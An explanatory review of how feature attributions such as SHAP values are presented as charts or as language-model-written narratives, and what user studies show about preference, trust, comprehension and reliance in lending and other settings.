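# Prose or chart: how the format of an AI explanation affects understanding and reliance

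## From attribution scores to a chart or a written account

A feature attribution is a set of numbers that measure how much each input, or *feature*, raised or lowered a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Banks use such models to estimate whether a loan applicant will default, and schools use them to estimate whether a student will fail. The most accurate models are usually too complicated for anyone to see directly why they made a prediction. For a loan applicant, an attribution might show how much an overdrawn account and the lack of a job each contributed to the prediction. Attribution methods belong to explainable AI (XAI), a field that tries to make model outputs intelligible to the people who use them or are affected by them.

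Attribution scores are usually presented to readers in a chart. Since about 2023, researchers have also tried giving the scores to a large language model and asking it for a few sentences of plain prose. Such a text is a *narrative*, and the language model that writes it is the *narrator*. The chart and the narrative start from the same scores, so any difference in their effect on readers has to come from the presentation.

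### Where the numbers come from

Most of the experiments use SHAP values. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the idea from game theory, where a Shapley value is one player's fair share of what a team has earned together. Here the features are the players and the prediction is the winnings. The shares add up exactly, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy:

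$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i$$

In this formula, $x$ is the data on one applicant, $f$ is the model, and $f(x)$ is its prediction for that applicant. $M$ is the number of features, and $\phi_i$ is the SHAP value of feature $i$, which is positive if the feature pushed the prediction up and negative if it pushed it down. The base value $\phi_0$ is the model's average prediction, the best guess for an applicant you know nothing about.

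Suppose a bank uses a model to predict the risk that an applicant will fail to repay. The average predicted risk is 0.30, but the model predicts 0.60 for one applicant. SHAP divides up the difference as follows.

| | Contribution to predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Base value | 0.30 |
| Overdrawn account | +0.18 |
| Unemployed | +0.12 |
| Low savings | +0.07 |
| Short loan | −0.05 |
| All other features | −0.02 |
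| **Predicted risk** | **0.60** |

The +0.18 is an average over different orders of finding things out. Suppose the account and the job were the only two features. Learning about the overdraft first might raise the expected risk from 0.30 to 0.44, and the news about the job then takes it to 0.60. In the opposite order, unemployment takes it from 0.30 to 0.38, and the overdraft does the rest. The overdraft adds 0.14 in one order and 0.22 in the other, which averages to 0.18. Unemployment adds 0.16 or 0.08, which averages to 0.12. With more features the calculation runs over every possible order:

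$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any set of features without $i$, and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction for someone who knows only the features in $S$. Vertical bars denote the size of a set. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. Lundberg and Lee showed that this formula is the only additive rule that satisfies local accuracy, gives a missing feature zero, and never lowers a feature's value when the model changes to depend on it more.

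The exact sum takes a lot of computation, and the common shortcuts assume that features vary independently. Lending features rarely do, since people with overdrawn accounts tend to have low savings. *FINCH* (2025), a paper on visualising how features interact, warns that a SHAP plot may then attribute the joint influence of two correlated features to one of them, or split it between them. The combined 0.25 for the overdraft and the low savings is probably more reliable than the separate figure for either.

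### One applicant, three charts and a paragraph

The table above already displays the scores fairly completely. A *bar chart* shows them as ranked bars on either side of a zero line. The overdraft has the longest bar, 50% longer than the one for unemployment, and the short loan has a small bar on the other side. The bars themselves do not show the sum's starting or final value.

A *waterfall plot* puts the bars end to end. SHAP's documentation describes a plot that starts at the bottom from the average prediction and moves with each row, red for a positive contribution and blue for a negative one. The loan applicant's plot starts at 0.30, falls to 0.28 for all other features and to 0.23 for the short loan, then rises through 0.30 and 0.42 to 0.60. By default the plot has room for ten rows and merges the least important features into one. For XGBoost, a popular type of model built from decision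 trees, the default units are log-odds, the logarithm of the risk divided by one minus the risk. The same applicant's plot would then run from −0.85 to 0.41, on an axis that few loan officers could interpret.

A *force plot* shows the contributions as arrows along one line. Red arrows with a combined length of 0.37 point towards higher risk, blue arrows with a combined length of 0.07 point towards lower risk, and they meet at 0.60. Small contributions are again easy to miss, because by default SHAP labels a feature only if its contribution exceeds five per cent of the total, ignoring signs. The cut-off for this applicant is 0.022, so if the remaining −0.02 came from a single feature, that feature would not be labelled.

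A narrative for the same applicant might read:

> The model estimates this applicant's risk of default at 60 per cent, twice its average of 30 per cent. The overdrawn account raised the risk most, since an overdraft often means that someone is already struggling to cover monthly bills. Unemployment also raised it, because repayments are harder to keep up without a regular income, as did low savings. The short loan term lowered the risk slightly.

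### How a narrator gets its instructions

Several later narrators build on a recipe from Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*. They called their texts XAIstories and had GPT-4 write them. For SHAP values the prompt has these parts:

1. A description of the data: what the model predicts and what each feature means.
2. An explanation of how SHAP works, followed by the model's prediction for this case and whether it turned out to be correct.
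3. The task. The narrator should write a plausible, fluent story about why the model could have made this prediction, use only the features with the largest SHAP values in either direction, stop at eight sentences and end with a summary.
4. A table with the value and the SHAP value of every feature.

A bank could not fill in all of the second part for a live application, because nobody knows yet whether the applicant will repay. The third part calls for a *plausible* story about why the model *could* have predicted something, which is close to an invitation to supply reasons. Martens and colleagues defend the summary and the length limit partly by arguing that both can make a narrative more persuasive, which is an odd goal when the prediction being explained may be wrong.

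Later prompts differ in what they include and ask for. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) cut the table to the four largest contributions and add each feature's average value for comparison. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) ask for at most 250 words on the top three features. They also tell the narrator to leave out the SHAP values and to tell the applicant what to do next. The term "narrator" comes from *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024), whose system imitates a few sample narratives that the user has written.

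Detailed instructions help language models describe attribution scores more accurately. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested four models with their full prompt and with a minimal one that contained the same data. With the full prompt, the models put 82 to 93 per cent of the features in the right order of importance, compared with 64 to 80 per cent with the minimal one. They also gave the correct direction of influence for 96 to 99 per cent of the features, compared with 77 to 92 per cent.

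### What prose drops and what it adds

The loan narrative omits the −0.02 contribution. It describes the sizes of the others only as "most heavily", "also" and "slightly", so a reader can't tell whether the overdraft counted for a little more than unemployment or for three times as much. Prose can include the numbers, though. *LLMs for XAI* (Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni, 2024) tried one prompt that bans every number from the narrative and another that requires all of them. In *Explingo*, a sample narrative about a house price gives the contribution of the living space in dollars. Charts also leave things out, as the ten-row limit and the missing labels show, but they preserve the size of every contribution they draw.

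The claims that prose adds are harder to undo. The loan narrative uses "since" and "because" to give reasons that have no basis in the table, which lists +0.12 next to unemployment and nothing about regular income. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call such additions *assumptions*. In one of their examples, a model predicts football awards. The number of fouls lowered a team's chances, and the narrative explained that people do not appreciate aggressive play. The researchers distinguish assumptions from faithfulness. A *faithful narrative* correctly reports the attribution's features, values, directions and ranking, all of which anyone can check against the table. Assumptions can't be checked that way, and one may be sensible about the world yet have nothing to do with what the model learned. A few of the data scientists who read XAIstories complained about this, and one called it "postulating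 beyond the facts".

A narrative can also add advice. One in Van den Bulck and colleagues tells a rejected applicant that the most useful step would be to ask for a loan of about 18 months instead of 48. SHAP values divide up the prediction the model made, and they do not forecast what it would predict for a different application. In an example from the SHAP documentation, a capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowers one person's predicted chance of having a high income, and the waterfall plot cannot show what a larger or smaller gain would have done. The documentation does not explain this odd result and suggests a closer look at the data, whereas a narrator instructed to be plausible would very likely have supplied a reason.

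### The case for prose and the case for charts

People who favour prose argue mainly that readers need training to understand attribution charts. Chromik's *Making SHAP Rap* cites earlier work by Kaur and colleagues in which even machine-learning experts misread SHAP's plots. Lay readers are unlikely to do better. One participant in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what explanations European data-protection law requires, thought that plain text would probably suit an average consumer better than the plot.

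Bank staff have had similar trouble. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people who pass criminal funds through their accounts. Its analysts found waterfall plots slow to read and had to know how the model defined its features. The narratives described "a sudden spike in inflows" where the chart showed the label `txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum` and a value of +0.34. Analysts reported forming a first hypothesis faster with the narratives, though a chart with a readable label would also have produced some of that gain.

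The other argument for a written account comes from science communication research, cited by Martens and colleagues, which finds that non-experts understand and remember stories more easily than technical exposition. The same research finds that stories are more persuasive, which is desirable only when the prediction deserves to be believed.

A third argument, that natural language removes the need to choose which features to show, seems weaker. In MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language*, Kalyan Veeramachaneni of the *Explingo* team points out that a bar chart becomes unwieldy with more than a hundred features, so a designer has to pick perhaps ten and leave readers wondering about the rest. But every narrator described above also leaves features out, because it works from a shortened table or is instructed to mention only the largest contributions. Readers are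 less likely to notice the omission in a narrative than in a chart.

The simplest argument for charts is that people can compare lengths and colours before they start reading. Chromik's interface relies on this by shading each cell of a loan table red or green according to its contribution. A chart also adds no made-up reasons, because plotting code only draws the numbers it receives and doesn't explain why unemployment, for example, should matter. Chromik considers this a drawback because it leaves all the interpretation to the user. His interface therefore fills sentence templates with SHAP values, without using a language model, which shows that written explanations don't have to include made-up reasons either. Users of the prototype liked the simple wording, but one wanted an overall summary of each loan request, which a language model can easily write.

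### Three places where an error can sit

Between the applicant and the reader there are three steps, and each can go wrong without the others.

The *prediction* can be wrong. If most applicants like this one repay their loans, a default risk of 0.60 is too high, although a single repaid loan wouldn't show that.

The *attribution* can be wrong about the model. The model may have produced 0.60 mostly because of the savings, while the attribution pointed to the overdraft because of a shortcut in its calculation.

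The *narration* can be wrong about the attribution. For example, Martens and colleagues printed a sample loan narrative in which GPT-4 wrote that the applicant lives in "their own house", but the paper's table lists the applicant's housing as rented.

Faithfulness tests measure only how well the narrative matches the SHAP table. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues state that they assume the table is correct, so a narrative can score perfectly even when the table misdescribes the model or the model misjudges the applicant. The reader then sees a coherent story with no sign of either error.

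Narrators also make more errors when a table contradicts common sense. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues gave narrators tables in which they had reversed the direction of every contribution, so that scoring goals, for instance, lowered a football team's chances of an award. The narrators got at most about 4 per cent of the directions wrong with the original tables, but 15 to 31 per cent wrong with the reversed ones, where they gave the sensible direction instead of the one in the table.

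Such surprises also occur in attributions that no one has altered. In a set of German loan data that Van den Bulck and colleagues used, a "critical" credit history counts in the applicant's favour. They had five language models write narratives for 400 unfavourable decisions in lending, employment and education. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 98.6 per cent of the directions correctly and GPT-4.1 94.4 per cent, but the figures for the small models Ministral 14B and GPT-4o mini were only 76.2 and 71.2 per cent. In 86 per cent of the errors, the narrative presented a favourable feature as a reason for the refusal, which Van den Bulck and colleagues call a *plausible falsehood*. These errors are hard to spot for a reader who has only the text, because the false version is the one that common sense would predict. In *Explingo*, a second language model grades each narrative against the SHAP values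 before anyone reads it, and the system can fall back on the chart when the grade is poor.

### What the experiments measure

A claim that one format "works better" can refer to any of five outcomes.

| Outcome | What it measures | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Which format people say they would rather have | "Would you choose the chart or the text?" |
| Trust | How accurate people think the model is, and how willing they say they are to let it decide | "Would you trust this model with your own application?" |
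| Perceived understanding | How well people say they understand the model | "How well do you understand this decision, from 1 to 7?" |
| Comprehension | How well people answer questions that have a correct answer | "Did the length of the loan raise or lower the risk?" |
| Reliance | How often people follow the AI's prediction | Whether a loan officer turns the applicant down |

Preference, trust and perceived understanding are self-reported, whereas comprehension is scored against correct answers and reliance is measured by what people do. People's reports can differ from their performance. When Chromik tested his interface on 16 people, 11 felt that they understood at least which features mattered most, but only six of those 11 beat random guessing when they had to predict the model's output themselves.

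In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed 818 non-experts various charts of models' decisions. The better people understood a biased model, the less they trusted it, mainly because they had noticed the bias. Kaufman and colleagues also object to the common practice of measuring trust by whether people accept a model's outputs, since someone may follow a recommendation while distrusting its source. In this report, that kind of acceptance is called reliance.

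A high rate of reliance can be good or bad, depending on whether the predictions are correct. *Over-reliance* means following the AI when it is wrong. *Appropriate reliance* means following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An experiment can measure appropriate reliance only if participants see some wrong predictions.

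## Which format people say they prefer and trust

Most people who see an explanation both as a chart and as prose say they prefer the prose. The best-known figure overstates the margin because it comes from people who never saw a chart. It is less clear whether prose also makes people trust a model more. The most detailed evidence on trust comes from a study that added text to charts instead of replacing the charts with text.

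### Stories rated without a chart

The best-known figure comes from the second of four surveys that Martens and colleagues ran on their XAIstories. Respondents said the story was a convincing interpretation of the model's prediction in 93.2 per cent of cases, or about 123 of 132 judgements. The researchers recruited 70 people without data-science training on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 66 who completed the survey and passed an attention check. Each respondent judged two cases. In one, a model had predicted that a student would fail mathematics. Respondents saw a table of the student's features, a note that the prediction was correct, and a narrative that mentioned poor health, past failures and frequent absences.

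The survey did not include a SHAP plot, so a yes doesn't mean the story was better than a plot. Yes was also the easier answer, because the alternative was "No (please explain)" and people who are paid per task have little reason to pick the option that takes longer. Knowing that the student had failed probably made the story more believable too.

Martens and colleagues write that these respondents found the narratives "more convincing", but they don't say more convincing than what. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) add a comparison in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, reporting that general users found the narratives "more convincing than the explanations alone" in 93 per cent of cases, but nobody in Martens and colleagues' survey saw the SHAP explanation alone.

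The first survey had no chart either. It used images that a classifier had mislabelled, such as a lighthouse labelled a missile. GPT-4 received a *counterfactual*, a part of the image that changes the label when blurred (here, a cloud), and wrote a short story about the mistake. The 82 respondents wrote their own two-line explanation before comparing it with GPT-4's. In 75.4 per cent of cases they found GPT-4's version at least as convincing as their own. Martens and colleagues tested this against 50 per cent, but because ties counted in GPT-4's favour, random choices between "less", "equally" and "more" convincing would give about 67 per cent. Stories that GPT-4 wrote without the counterfactual scored almost the same, at 66.8 per cent.

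For the third survey, Martens and colleagues recruited data scientists from their own network, and 36 passed the attention check. This group saw the force plot and the SHAP values as well as the narrative. They found the narrative convincing in 77.8 per cent of cases and a valuable addition to the plot in 81.4 per cent. They were much less enthusiastic about using narratives in their own work.

| Share agreeing that narratives... | Lay respondents | Data scientists, for their own use | Data scientists, for a general audience |
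|---|---|---|---|
| are easy to interpret | 92.4% | 61.1% | 91.7% |
| increase confidence in one's understanding | 79.7% | 38.9% | 91.7% |
| speed up understanding | 87.5% | 44.4% | 88.9% |
| are something they would like to use | 92.2% | 61.1% | 83.3% |

Only 14 of the 36 data scientists felt more confident with the narrative than without it. They could already read the plot, and six of them saw little added value in a text that mostly repeated it. Yet 33 of the 36 expected narratives to make a general audience more confident. This was a guess about other people, but it matches what the lay respondents reported. The lay respondents had seen no other explanation, so they were comparing the narrative with a bare table of features.

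*Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, a paper on detecting irregular heartbeats, includes a survey of 12 cardiologists. Eleven agreed that reports combining SHAP values with a language model's text increase trust in the prediction. All 12 reviewed the same set of combined reports, so their answers can't separate the effect of the text from that of the SHAP values.

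### What people say after seeing both

Martens and colleagues compared the formats in their fourth survey, which showed 68 lay respondents four SHAP plots and four stories about loan applicants. The survey mainly tested comprehension, but it also asked respondents to rate both formats. They favoured the stories on ease (79.0 per cent), confidence (79.4 per cent), speed (72.1 per cent) and likelihood of use (85.3 per cent). These figures, not the 93 per cent, are the evidence in XAIstories for a preference over charts. Although respondents rated the stories as faster, they took 10.6 per cent longer with them on average, a difference that was not statistically significant.

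A smaller study points the same way. In the pilot for *LLMs for XAI*, Zytek and colleagues showed 20 people from the recruitment site Prolific six predictions about house prices and students, each as a bar chart and as a narrative. At the end, 12 participants preferred narratives overall, four preferred plots and four had no preference. A sign test can check whether a split like this might be chance. It drops the four undecided people and asks how often 16 tosses of a fair coin would come out at least as lopsided as 12 to 4, in either direction:

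$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{16}{12}+\binom{16}{13}+\binom{16}{14}+\binom{16}{15}+\binom{16}{16}}{2^{16}} = 2 \times \frac{2517}{65536} \approx 0.077$$

That is slightly above the conventional threshold of 0.05. If one more person had chosen the narrative instead of the plot, $p$ would have been 0.02, so the pilot is too small to settle much. Its other two comparisons provide weaker evidence. Eleven participants found narratives easier to understand and five found plots easier ($p \approx 0.21$). Twelve found narratives more informative and six found plots more informative ($p \approx 0.24$).

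The same participants also rated every explanation on five-point scales. Narratives averaged 4.55 for clarity and plots 3.57. The gap was widest for sufficient detail, at 4.17 against 2.99, even though both formats covered the same three features. One possible reason is that the narrator also received each feature's average value, so a narrative could describe a basement as smaller than usual. A chart could mark the average as well. Zytek and colleagues also used the narratives they had rated best in an earlier test of 180 texts. This gave the narratives an advantage they would not have at a bank that generates one for every applicant.

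Showing people both formats can change their ratings. *Mind the XAI Gap* (Paraschou, Arapakis and colleagues, 2025) used fitness-tracker data and a model that sorts people's records into positive or negative well-being. The chart came from LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple model around a single prediction, and the text from the small language model Llama 3 8B. Of the 56 participants, 39 were from science and engineering fields. At first, 25 people rated only the chart and 31 rated only the text. Then everyone saw and rated both. The scores below run from −3 to 3 and combine ratings of how supportive, easy, efficient and clear the explanation was.

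| | Chart | Text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person rates one format | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Each person rates both | −0.16 | 1.00 | 1.16 |

The difference between prose and chart was four times as large in the second round as in the first, and was statistically significant only in the second. The explanations were the same in both rounds. Perhaps people can only tell that a chart is awkward once they have seen an alternative. They may also have exaggerated the contrast, or guessed which format the researchers had designed. Whatever the reason, an applicant who receives a single explanation from a bank is in the same position as participants in the first round, where the evidence for prose is weak. The groups in that round were small, so the study could have missed a moderate advantage.

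The text also did not strictly restate the chart, because Llama estimated the importance of the features itself, with a few LIME explanations as examples. Its rankings were close to LIME's, but differences in content could still explain some of the difference in ratings.

Several studies suggest that people like to have both formats. In *GraphXAIN* (2024), 20 machine-learning researchers and practitioners rated explanations of graph neural networks, which make predictions from networks of linked items, such as basketball players who interact on Twitter. Each participant saw a diagram with feature scores, a narrative, and the two together. On a five-point scale, understandability averaged 3.3 for the diagram, 4.3 for the narrative and 4.4 for the combination. Trust was reliably higher for the combination than for the diagram (4.2 against 3.3, $p = 0.005$), but not for the narrative alone (3.8,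 $p = 0.254$). The combination scored higher than the diagram on all eight questions, but reliably higher than the narrative on only one, about how suitable the explanation was for communicating predictions to others.

*iLLuMinaTE* (Swamy, Romano and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger preference. The researchers asked 114 university students to imagine taking three online courses and to choose between explanations of their predicted results. Each choice included three explanations written by a language model and one conventional one. The students preferred a language model's explanation 89.52 per cent of the time, clearly more than the 75 per cent that random choices would have produced. Every option included both a short text and a graph, so the result doesn't show that students prefer prose to charts. The language model's explanations were also written to give students concrete advice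 on how to improve.

People's comments help explain these preferences. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake product reviews, participants compared written explanations with highlighting of the suspicious features. They found the written explanations easier to follow and said the detail and coherence increased their trust.

Some people also like charts. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports interviews with cardiovascular healthcare professionals about several kinds of explanation. Some could not read the SHAP chart at first, and one said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." After a brief explanation, most found it intuitive, and many praised the bars and colours for giving a quick overview. They had more trouble with the labels and units than with the idea of a chart. A few lines on how to read the chart may therefore provide part of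 what people like about a narrative.

### Adding text to a chart

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested the effect of adding a written explanation to a chart. They recruited 128 people on Prolific and showed them seven visualizations, including a SHAP diagram of one patient's mortality risk, a ranking of the features in a credit model and a heatmap of a circuit board. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the explanation for each image. Half the participants saw all seven images without the text and then again with it, and the other half saw them with the text first. After each image, they rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about understanding how the model works and one about trusting its prediction.

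| | Image alone | Image with text | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 | +0.35 (0.27 to 0.43) |
| Perceived trust | 3.76 | 4.01 | +0.26 (0.18 to 0.33) |

Individual results varied a lot around the averages. The median participant gained only 0.14 points on each measure, equal to ticking one box higher for one of the seven images. Perceived understanding rose for 55.5 per cent of participants, stayed the same for 18.8 per cent and fell for 25.8 per cent. The pattern for trust was similar.

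The evidence for a gain in trust also depends on people having rated both versions, much as in Paraschou and colleagues' study. Truss and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the first half of each person's session, to compare people who had seen the text with people who had not. The difference in perceived understanding was unchanged at 0.35, but the difference in trust shrank to 0.095 ($p = 0.40$). This analysis is much less precise, and its interval for the trust difference, −0.13 to 0.32, includes the original estimate. The text may well raise trust in people who see only one version, but the study doesn't confirm it.

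People who rarely use explanation tools gained more on both measures. The text may help those who can't read the charts, but frequent users also started with higher ratings and had less room to improve. Fifty-nine per cent of participants said they used explanation tools at least weekly, which is surprisingly high for people recruited as ordinary users. Some may have counted any AI tool.

The time people spent on each page raises a more basic doubt about whether they read the text. The median was 21.4 seconds without the text and 22.7 seconds with it, and the statistical model showed no reliable increase. The circuit-board text has about 200 words, which would take most people around 50 seconds to read. Yet the median time on that page was 14.8 seconds, including the time needed to enter the ratings, which was slightly less than without the text. Most participants must have skimmed it or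 skipped parts. Even so, this image had the largest gains of the seven, at 0.53 points for perceived understanding and 0.40 for trust. Headings and a glance at a key sentence may have been enough to help, or people may have felt better informed simply because the page had an explanation.

An earlier sample of 63 people saw texts by the older model GPT-4o for the same seven images. Perceived understanding rose by 0.43 and trust by 0.30, somewhat larger gains than in the later sample, so the effect isn't limited to one model's texts. Median page time rose by 92 per cent, from 21.4 to 41.1 seconds. These participants apparently read much more of the text than the later sample did, and designers should not assume that an added explanation takes users no extra time. The two samples differed in both participants and texts, so the comparison can't show that GPT-4o wrote better explanations or that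 longer reading caused the larger gains.

### Favourable information in the text

The texts included information that the images did not. The narrator had instructions to describe what the model does, how to read the image and what it means in this case, and to add an example or analogy. It also had to close with how the explanation helps real users, with "fewer false positives" among the suggested benefits, and to include any accuracy improvements reported in the source studies. So the circuit-board text ends with the finding that heatmaps raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82 to 93 per cent. People who saw only the image didn't get this information, which is a good reason to trust the system whether or not one understands the heatmap.

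Truss and colleagues checked how much such figures mattered. Three of the seven texts included performance information, favourable in two and unfavourable in one. Without the images with those three texts, the gains were 0.33 for perceived understanding and 0.22 for trust, only slightly smaller than before, so performance figures can't account for most of the effect. But the remaining four texts still came from a prompt that asked for practical benefits and a supportive framing. A fairer test would compare the text with an equally long one that explains how to read the chart and leaves out the benefits.

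### Does feeling informed produce the trust?

Truss and colleagues argue that the text raises trust by way of perceived understanding. They support this with a *mediation analysis*, which splits an effect into a part that runs through a middle step and a part that doesn't. For each participant they calculated the change in perceived understanding, $\Delta U$, and the change in trust, $\Delta T$, between the two versions. Leaving out an adjustment for each person's general level of ratings, which made almost no difference, the model is:

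$$\Delta U = a + \text{error}, \qquad \Delta T = c' + b\,\Delta U + \text{error}$$

Here $a$ is the average gain in perceived understanding, 0.351. The slope $b$ is 0.682, so a participant whose perceived understanding rose by one point more than another's tended to gain 0.68 points more in trust. The remainder $c'$ is the gain in trust expected for someone whose perceived understanding did not change, and it is only 0.016. The total gain in trust then splits up as follows:

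$$0.255 \approx \underbrace{0.351 \times 0.682}_{0.239\text{ through understanding}} + \underbrace{0.016}_{\text{everything else}}$$

Perceived understanding seems to account for almost all of the gain in trust. The interval for this indirect effect runs from 0.115 to 0.380, entirely above zero.

The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show that one rating causes the other. Truss and colleagues controlled who saw the text and when, which supports the claim that the text changed the ratings, but they did not control how well people felt they understood the model. The slope $b$ is only a correlation between two answers the same person gave about the same page. Anything that raises both answers will produce it, such as a professional-looking text, a liking for written explanations or a wish to please the researchers.

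The influence could also run the other way, with trust in a system making people feel that they understand it better. In a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, with trust as the middle step, trust accounts for about 0.22 of the 0.35-point gain in perceived understanding, so the data are consistent with either direction. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis does not establish a causal mechanism, and that a logical-sounding text may create only an illusion of understanding. To test the causal path, an experiment would have to change people's understanding separately, for example by training some of them to read the charts, and measure whether their trust also changed.

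### What one trust question can measure

Most of these studies measure trust with a single question, and the wording varies. Truss and colleagues ask whether people trust the prediction. In the *GraphXAIN* survey, participants say whether the explanation increased their trust in the prediction. Zytek and colleagues more usefully ask whether the explanation helps people know *when* to trust the algorithm, and narratives scored 3.86 on this question, compared with 3.09 for plots. But their pilot did not test whether people could tell good predictions from bad ones, and people may wrongly believe that they can.

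Asking only one question also makes it hard to separate trust from a habit of giving high marks. Truss and colleagues report that each person's trust ratings were fairly consistent across the seven images (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.84). This could be because some people are more trusting than others or because some tick "agree" more readily. Asking several differently worded questions about each image, including some where agreement means distrust, would help to distinguish these explanations.

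Average trust was higher with the text for all seven images, including the one whose text contained unfavourable information about performance. If the texts had mainly helped people judge the models, we might expect trust to fall for a weak model, as it did for the biased models in Kaufman and colleagues' study. The seven images were not chosen to include bad models, so the uniform rise doesn't prove that people's trust was misplaced. But because trust rose for every image, the study can't show whether the texts informed people or reassured them.

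Choosing a format by satisfaction ratings can mean choosing the less useful one. *Graphionale* (2026) compares presenting a language model's own reasoning as text and as a graph. With verbal problems, the graph reduced people's excessive trust and helped them correct the AI's errors, yet they rated it 0.76 points lower than the text for satisfaction and 0.72 points lower for usability. With visual puzzles, the graph made people worse at judging when to trust the AI, but they rated it 0.74 points higher for satisfaction and 0.99 points higher for engagement.

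## Whether readers understand the model better

Comprehension tests use questions with right answers, so feeling well informed isn't enough to pass them. They are less common than surveys of opinion. Truss and colleagues, for instance, measured only perceived understanding. When a test compares a narrative with a chart, the result depends on both, so almost any text will do well by comparison if most people misread the chart.

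### How well people read the charts

*Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared the bar chart, the waterfall plot and the force plot. Its first experiment had 267 participants from Prolific, all with at least a bachelor's degree. A model had predicted the prices of two Boston houses from 12 features. Each participant saw a different type of chart for each house and answered nine questions about it. Two questions were about which features mattered most, four were about the direction of a feature's influence, and three were about how contributions combine.

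The published regression gives its results in log-odds. For a typical participant, they translate into these chances of a correct answer:

| Question about | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important features | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Direction of influence | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Combined contributions | 49% | 56% | 40% |

Readers did about equally well with the bar chart and the waterfall plot. The waterfall plot was slightly better for seeing how contributions add up, which it is meant to make easy, but mainly among people who had already practised on another chart. Readers did worst with the force plot, especially when they saw it first.

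The low scores for direction are surprising, since all three charts show direction by colour and position. Part of the reason is that two of the four questions asked what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased. SHAP values can't show this, because they only divide the model's prediction among the features. Yet 91 per cent of participants expected the price to rise or fall. Collaris and colleagues suspect that people relied on common sense, such as the idea that more crime must make a house cheaper, and mistook this for knowledge of the model.

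A second experiment, with 279 people, tested revised designs in which the waterfall plot read from top to bottom and the force plot had its positive contributions on the right. Neither change raised scores noticeably, although the force plot's disadvantage became less clear. Across all 546 participants, self-rated visual skill and knowledge of AI did not help people read any particular chart, and those who claimed more knowledge of AI did slightly worse overall. Collaris and colleagues tentatively recommend the plain bar chart.

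The force plot did better in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, where 438 people each saw one of six displays of a loan model's decisions. They had to say whether the model would approve the loan, which feature mattered most and which features pushed towards yes or no. The force plot averaged 38.7 points, close to the waterfall plot's 39.7. This model had only five features, which may explain why the force plot was easier to read than in the housing study. LIME's display scored highest, at 41.2. All the displays used the same ranking and contributions, so LIME's small lead probably came from its layout, which adds a bar for the predicted probability and a table of the applicant's data.

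Two displays scored much lower. One was graphs showing how the prediction would change as each feature varied (23.9 points). The other, Anchors (23.0), mostly uses words to give an if-then rule that holds for similar cases. Neither states each feature's contribution, which two of the three questions were about. To test whether this omission was the problem, Kaufman and colleagues added the model's output and the size and direction of each contribution to the graphs. Comprehension rose by 0.68 standard deviations, a fairly large effect.

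Trust fell by 0.26 standard deviations in the same experiment, and for a good reason, since the model recommended loans for 24 per cent of men and 1.4 per cent of women in a test set. Across the six displays, comprehension and trust were negatively correlated (−0.28). In a mediation analysis, perceived bias accounted for almost all of this relationship. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust, so the indirect effect was a loss of about 0.63 points of trust per point of comprehension. The remaining direct effect of comprehension was 0.05 and not statistically significant. A narrative that explained this model well should therefore have made people more suspicious of it.

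Kaufman and colleagues also asked people how well they understood the model. These ratings had a correlation of only 0.33 with comprehension scores, accounting for about 11 per cent of the variation, so they are a poor substitute for a comprehension test.

### Stories against SHAP plots

The fourth XAIstories survey is the most direct test of whether people understand an attribution better as a narrative or as a chart. Martens and colleagues asked lay respondents to imagine working at a bank and reviewing a model's assessments of loan applicants. Of 75 people, 68 completed the survey and passed an attention check. They answered each of four questions once with a story and once with a SHAP plot:

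1. Which one-sentence summary best describes why this person got a poor (or good) assessment?
2. If two named features increased or decreased, how would this be likely to affect the model's decision?
3. Which statement corresponds to the story (or plot)?
4. If the bank accepts only clients with above-average creditworthiness, which decision would you make?

The first three questions have correct answers. The fourth doesn't, so the researchers counted how often respondents made the same decision as the model.

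| | Story | SHAP plot | Difference | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the summary | 83.8% | 33.8% | 50.0 points | < 0.001 |
| 2. Effect of a change | 64.7% | 48.5% | 16.2 points | 0.029 |
| 3. Choose the matching statement | 67.6% | 61.7% | 5.9 points | 0.237 |
| 4. Agreement with the model | 44.1% | 44.1% | 0 points | 0.500 |

Respondents averaged 72.0 per cent correct on the three comprehension questions with stories and 48.0 per cent with plots. Most of that gap comes from question 1, which accounts for 34 of the 49 additional correct answers with stories. Without that question, the averages are 66.2 and 55.1 per cent, and the gap shrinks from 24 points to 11.

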